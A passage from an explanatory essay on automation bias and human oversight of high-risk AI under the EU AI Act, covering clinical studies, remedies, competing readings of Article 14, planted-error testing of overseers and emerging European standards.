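| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
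| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations, which highlight the spot where the AI found something, also led physicians to accept its advice faster, whether or not the advice was right. The highlight doesn't show whether the AI interpreted the finding correctly.

More recent evidence is more favourable to explanations that set out the reasoning. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A bare diagnosis raised it by 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

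Part of the advantage may come from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The difference between the two formats also became less certain after the researchers accounted for the radiologists' backgrounds. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study, the format with five diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice, so listing alternatives doesn't ensure that a reviewer considers them properly.

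An explanation seems most useful when the reviewer can compare each step with evidence in front of her. If a model bases its diagnosis on a mass in the right eye, a radiologist can look for it. By contrast, a recruiter who reads that an applicant's age lowered the score by two points learns how the software reached its result, but she has no evidence that the result is wrong.

### What reduces over-reliance

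One simple remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's output. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared designs that force people to think, including this one, with designs that only add an explanation. The former reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. Deciding first also takes longer because reviewers have to do the whole task themselves, so an employer that bought the software to save time will be tempted to switch the feature off.

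Another remedy is to show how uncertain the system is, as the EDPS recommends. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

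This is one of the few tests of a remedy with a recent model, and the improvement is large enough to matter. But the physicians received both aids together, so we can't tell which one worked. The traffic light is as much a second automated check as a display of uncertainty. It will fail where all the models make the same mistake, and may then give the physician false confidence.

A system can also withhold its least reliable outputs. In the knee study, the researchers identified a middle range of scores in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Using the existing readings, they estimated that hiding those suggestions would have prevented 41.7% of the cases of automation bias, or about 55 of the 132, but they did not test this with clinicians. A 2026 simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, suggests that withholding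 doubtful outputs helps when the person is more accurate than the model, but that showing everything is better when the model is more accurate.

The evidence for training is weaker. The physicians in the 2025 trial in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite their 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether the course helped. Training people to evaluate AI also doesn't replace practice in the task itself. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose hospitals introduced AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

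Other changes over those six months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the drop. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, it supports Bainbridge's warning that automation weakens the abilities its overseers need. Hospitals could respond by having doctors regularly work without AI and measuring how well they do.

### What the reviewer knows that the system doesn't

A reviewer who has the same information as a more accurate system has little basis for telling when the system is wrong, but additional facts can provide one. Suppose the reviewer in the first example changes a decision only when a document proves it wrong, instead of judging files by her overall impression. If she finds such documents for 100 of the 500 errors and changes no correct decisions, the error rate falls from 5% to 4%. This is well below the 5.85% in the first example, even though she corrects half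 as many errors.

Such facts often come from outside the file, as Marta's bank statements did. The organisation has to give the reviewer time to ask for these facts and a way to enter them. Otherwise the review is only a second opinion on the same data.

Information that the system lacks helps only if it bears on the outcome. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought they were better than AI at judging "soft" qualities, such as how an applicant comes across in an interview. The experiment couldn't test this, and a good impression may predict little about job performance. An employer can partly check recruiters' judgment by recording why they depart from the ranking and tracking how the people they add perform.

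## What the law can demand where oversight does not work

The AI Act does not specify what happens if no design lets people effectively oversee a high-risk system. No court has ruled on this, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. The wording of Article 14 could mean that nobody may sell such a system, that system-level control may replace case-by-case review, or that the design must only enable oversight, even if people then fail to oversee the system effectively.

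Suppose an online lender receives 20,000 applications for consumer credit a day. A machine-learning system scores each applicant on several hundred details, and the lender answers within seconds. Its ten loan officers work a total of 4,200 minutes a day, which leaves less than 13 seconds per application. With 334 officers, the lender could allow seven minutes for each, but they would still find only some of the errors. An officer can notice that a missed payment belongs to somebody else, but she can't tell whether the system has weighted the several hundred details correctly, so nobody can effectively oversee this system case by case.

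### A ban on selling the system

Article 14(1) requires, without exception, that high-risk systems be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. The qualifications "when technically feasible" and "as appropriate and proportionate" appear only in later paragraphs. Article 14(4)(d) also requires that overseers be able to override the output "in any particular situation". On this reading, a provider that cannot meet the requirement is not allowed to sell the system.

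However, Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices, and systems that are too fast or complex to oversee are not among them. Annex III treats credit scoring as high-risk, so it is lawful under conditions. Article 14(3) requires providers to match oversight to the system's "level of autonomy", which suggests that the legislators expected some systems to be highly autonomous. A ban would also remove systems that make fewer mistakes than the loan officers who would replace them.

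Lawyers at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre, asked whether the Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk fields, but they did not settle the question (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*).

### Control of the system as a whole

A more permissive reading is that Article 14(1) requires people to oversee the system, not each output. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and they aim to "prevent or minimise" risks, not to eliminate them. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm each remote identification, a rule that would be largely unnecessary if Article 14 already required someone to review every output. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble mentions built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. The lender's system could, for example, stop sending refusals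 if their share rose by a quarter in one day.

The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg told the Dagstuhl seminar that people can monitor either every output or selected samples. She added that the Act's concept of oversight is narrower than the general one, because it requires that oversight take place while the system is in use and that the overseer be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output.

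But "commensurate" can also make the duty stricter, since a more autonomous system may need stronger measures. Monthly statistics and a stop button also don't let anyone override a result "in any particular situation". This reading is therefore convincing only if an officer can also open any application and change the result, even though she will never look at most of them.

### A design that enables oversight

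The most lenient reading of Article 14 relies on the words "designed", "can be" and "enabled". Bauer reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. This reading is also arguably fairer to the provider, because Article 26 leaves it to the lender to choose its officers and decide how many files they get.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures achieve their goal. They therefore reject the argument that a provider need not care whether overseers actually become aware of their bias. The provider must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it can easily foresee that a lender will rush its officers.

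This reading is right about isolated lapses. If a trained officer with enough time overlooks one wrong refusal, the provider has not necessarily breached Article 14. But if ordinary officers routinely miss such errors when using the provider's screens, the design has not enabled them to oversee the system.

### The lender under each reading

| Reading of Article 14 | May the provider sell the lender's system? | What if officers overlook a wrong refusal? |
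|---|---|---|
| Ban | No; it has to offer a simpler or slower system whose results officers can judge one by one | The provider should not have sold the system |
| System-level control | Yes, with operating limits, alerts, sampling, a stop function and a way to change any single result | One missed refusal proves little; a pattern that the controls fail to detect may prove a breach |
| Enabling design | Yes, with clear screens, a working override and information about automation bias | The provider has done its duty; the lender may have breached Article 26 |

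System-level control fits the text best because it gives a meaning to both "effectively" and "commensurate", but it doesn't make every system lawful. The lender would have to learn how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, for example by lending small amounts to a random sample of them. If neither the provider nor the lender can estimate the system's errors, nobody controls the system even as a whole, and the provider should not be allowed to sell it.

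Refused applicants keep their GDPR rights under all three readings because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, complying with the AI Act does not by itself exempt a decision from Article 22.

### Why the Act asks for awareness

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. The legislative history hardly explains why the bias is mentioned. The reference was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had warned in an opinion, citing experiments, that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the Act's final preamble does not repeat the warning.

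The wording may be cautious because research has not yet established what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI or what reduces it. Laux and Ruschemeier also infer from the Act's naming only over-reliance that it treats wrongly following an AI system as worse than wrongly rejecting its output. That protects human autonomy but accepts some human error.

Critics consider the law's focus on over-reliance too narrow. A cautious provider could design screens that make officers doubt every score, and applicants would then be harmed when officers overrode correct ones. The professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment mostly ignored the software, so a warning against over-reliance would have addressed the wrong problem.

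### Who has to provide it

Article 14 puts the duty on the provider because it follows EU product safety law, which mainly regulates manufacturers. But automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes. The provider designs the screens and writes the instructions, while a deployer such as a lender decides how many files an officer handles, how it trains her and whether she has to answer for her mistakes.

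Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the deployer's duty in Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They conclude that the lender must also make its officers aware of the bias, to the extent that the lender controls the causes. They call this interpretation plausible but not certain.

Awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself. The lender could show its officers a film about the bias and still give them only 13 seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if awareness proves insufficient, Article 14 would require providers and deployers to take proportionate measures that research has shown to reduce the bias.

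### Why a breach is hard to prove

Awareness is a state of mind that is hard to infer from a single wrong decision. An officer who confirmed a wrong refusal may have trusted the score blindly or read the file carefully and misjudged it. An authority could re-enact the review as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to cost too much in most cases. For now, they see expert testimony as the only viable kind of proof. An expert could examine the training material and check the time stamps of past decisions. If the logs show that an officer confirmed 300 refusals in 20 minutes, or one every four seconds, that would be strong evidence that she was not reviewing them properly, even without direct evidence of what she was thinking.

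To show that an overseer wrongly accepted an output, an authority must also establish what the right output would have been. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider states that its recruitment system selects people from every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. An employer using the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer may still consider it fair, and inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such figures. The provider, the employer and a court could therefore disagree about whether there was an error to catch.

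Regulators can have someone test whether the person overseeing an AI system can really overrule it. Bauer is therefore too pessimistic in concluding that they can observe only procedure, such as whether a company has assigned and trained someone. Bauer would have providers back their claims with a contractual promise to pay if the system fails.

### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. Its sample checklist covers whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The lender could probably tick all three boxes within a week without catching any more errors.

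In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the right cases. This measures effectiveness directly, but it takes time and trained researchers. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat the experiment after software updates or staff changes.

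Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment if the checklist gives no clear result. But a perfect score on the checklist can also mislead, as the lender's would. It would be safer to decide whether to add an experiment based on how much harm a missed error could do.

Current practice relies heavily on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) uses existing standards, audit manuals and research to translate the Act's requirements into concrete checks. It divides these into controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, including one that confirms that an operator can take over at any time.

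The Dagstuhl seminar proposed measures at four levels, which the lender could apply as follows:

| Level | What the seminar suggests measuring | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, overall success, costs | Cost of each wrong refusal corrected |
| Overseers | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental workload | Whether officers know which applicants the system tends to underrate |
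| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Wrong refusals before and after review |
| Support tools | How easily people can interpret them and how well they detect errors | Share of faulty files that trigger an alert |

For interventions, the seminar would also measure how long people take to resolve a problem and whether they follow the agreed procedure. Comparing results with and without oversight is the most informative measure because it includes the mistakes that overseers introduce. The other measures help explain a bad result.

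### A test with planted errors

The lender could run such a comparison by planting errors. Suppose its ten officers review a sample of 600 files a day. The lender prepares 2,000 test files whose facts it has verified, and in 200 of them it inserts an error that leads the system to a wrong result, such as another customer's missed payments. It mixes the test files into the officers' normal work over several weeks and makes sure no test result reaches a real customer.

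The officers catch 120 of the 200 errors, or 60%. Another set of 200 similar errors would give a slightly different result by chance, so the lender calculates a 95% confidence interval:

*0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07*

The officers' true rate is therefore probably between about 53% and 67%. With only 50 planted errors, the same 60% result would give a range of 46% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether the officers catch more than half. The formula also treats the errors as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if some officers are much better than others.

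The catch rate is meaningless without the number of wrongful overrides, because an officer who overturned every result would catch all 200 errors. Suppose the officers also changed 90 of the 1,800 correct results, or 5%. They would still have reduced the errors in the test from 200 to 170. But the lender planted errors in 10% of the test files, and the real system may be wrong in only 2% of cases.

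| Per 10,000 reviewed decisions | System wrong in 10% | System wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors the officers correct (60%) | 600 | 120 |
| Right results they change (5%) | 450 | 490 |
| Errors after review | 850 | 570 |

The same officers who improve the results in the test would almost triple the errors in real use. If an authority asked only for the catch rate, it would encourage the lender to have its officers overrule the system as often as possible.

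The test probably overstates how well the officers catch errors, because they are likely to be more alert when one file in ten is faulty than when one in 50 is. It also covers only errors for which the lender knows the right answer. The lender can plant a mixed-up record, but not a wrong weighting of several hundred details, because nobody knows what the right score would be. It has to rely on repayment data to detect weighting errors.

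### What the European standards may settle

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue in hindsight that it chose the best one possible. Small firms without compliance staff may instead avoid AI because they can't tell whether they would comply.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) explains that products following a standard receive a presumption of conformity if the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority would then start by assuming that the provider has met the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission must verify that a standard satisfies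 those requirements before citing it.

In December 2025, a single planned standard covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to AESIA's guide. Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute, DIN, published in August 2026, with comments open until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*).

The draft distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, and includes a clause on "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters evidently expect that people will be unable to intervene in some high-risk systems in real time, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban. If the final standard accepts other controls for such systems and the Commission cites it, most providers will follow it. System-level control could then become normal practice before any court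 has interpreted Article 14. But a standard cannot change the Act, and a court could still decide that these controls do not satisfy Article 14.

Another clause covers testing for automation bias. If the final version requires such tests, oversight will involve more than checklists. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may do less about workload, which the lender controls.

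Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that companies have to keep up with new findings on all relevant biases. They think testing each oversight arrangement could be the best method, but they doubt that legislators and standards bodies will require anything so expensive. A checklist verified by psychologists would be the cheaper alternative.

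The Commission has called the standards supporting the AI Act "long-overdue", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. In October 2025 the standards organisations agreed to set up small drafting groups and to allow publication without a final formal vote if the vote after public comment is positive, the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. A draft can still fail that earlier vote, as one on quality management did in early 2026, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter.

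Speed also makes it harder for outsiders to follow decisions that affect people's rights. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. According to ISO/IEC, it offers guidance to organisations of all types. Following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

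### Why there is no pass mark

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies whether catching 60% of errors is enough. The legal working group at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded that legal criteria alone cannot determine this, because any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. For example, a wrongly refused €200 loan, which the customer can ask the lender to reconsider, is less serious than a missed tumour.

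A fixed catch rate would also be the wrong target. Suppose one system makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions and its overseers catch 60% of them, which leaves 80. Another makes 50 errors in the same number of decisions and its overseers catch 20%, which leaves 40. Even if neither group of overseers adds new mistakes, a law that required a catch rate of at least 50% would allow the first system and forbid the second, although the second harms half as many people.

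Lawmakers could instead limit the harm that remains after oversight, as EU vehicle law does with its indicative limit on deaths per hour of driving. For the lender, they could limit the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses, both overall and in each group. Elected legislators have a better claim to set that limit than a standards committee does.

Authorities can act before that figure is available. The Act already requires providers to assess, in their technical documentation, the oversight measures their systems need. An authority could ask a provider to state there which errors overseers should catch, how often they should catch them and how many correct results they may change, and to support these statements with a test. This would be a modest version of Green's demand for proof beforehand. If the provider has no evidence that overseers or system-level controls reduce the risk,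 the authority should not accept its claim that people can effectively oversee the system.
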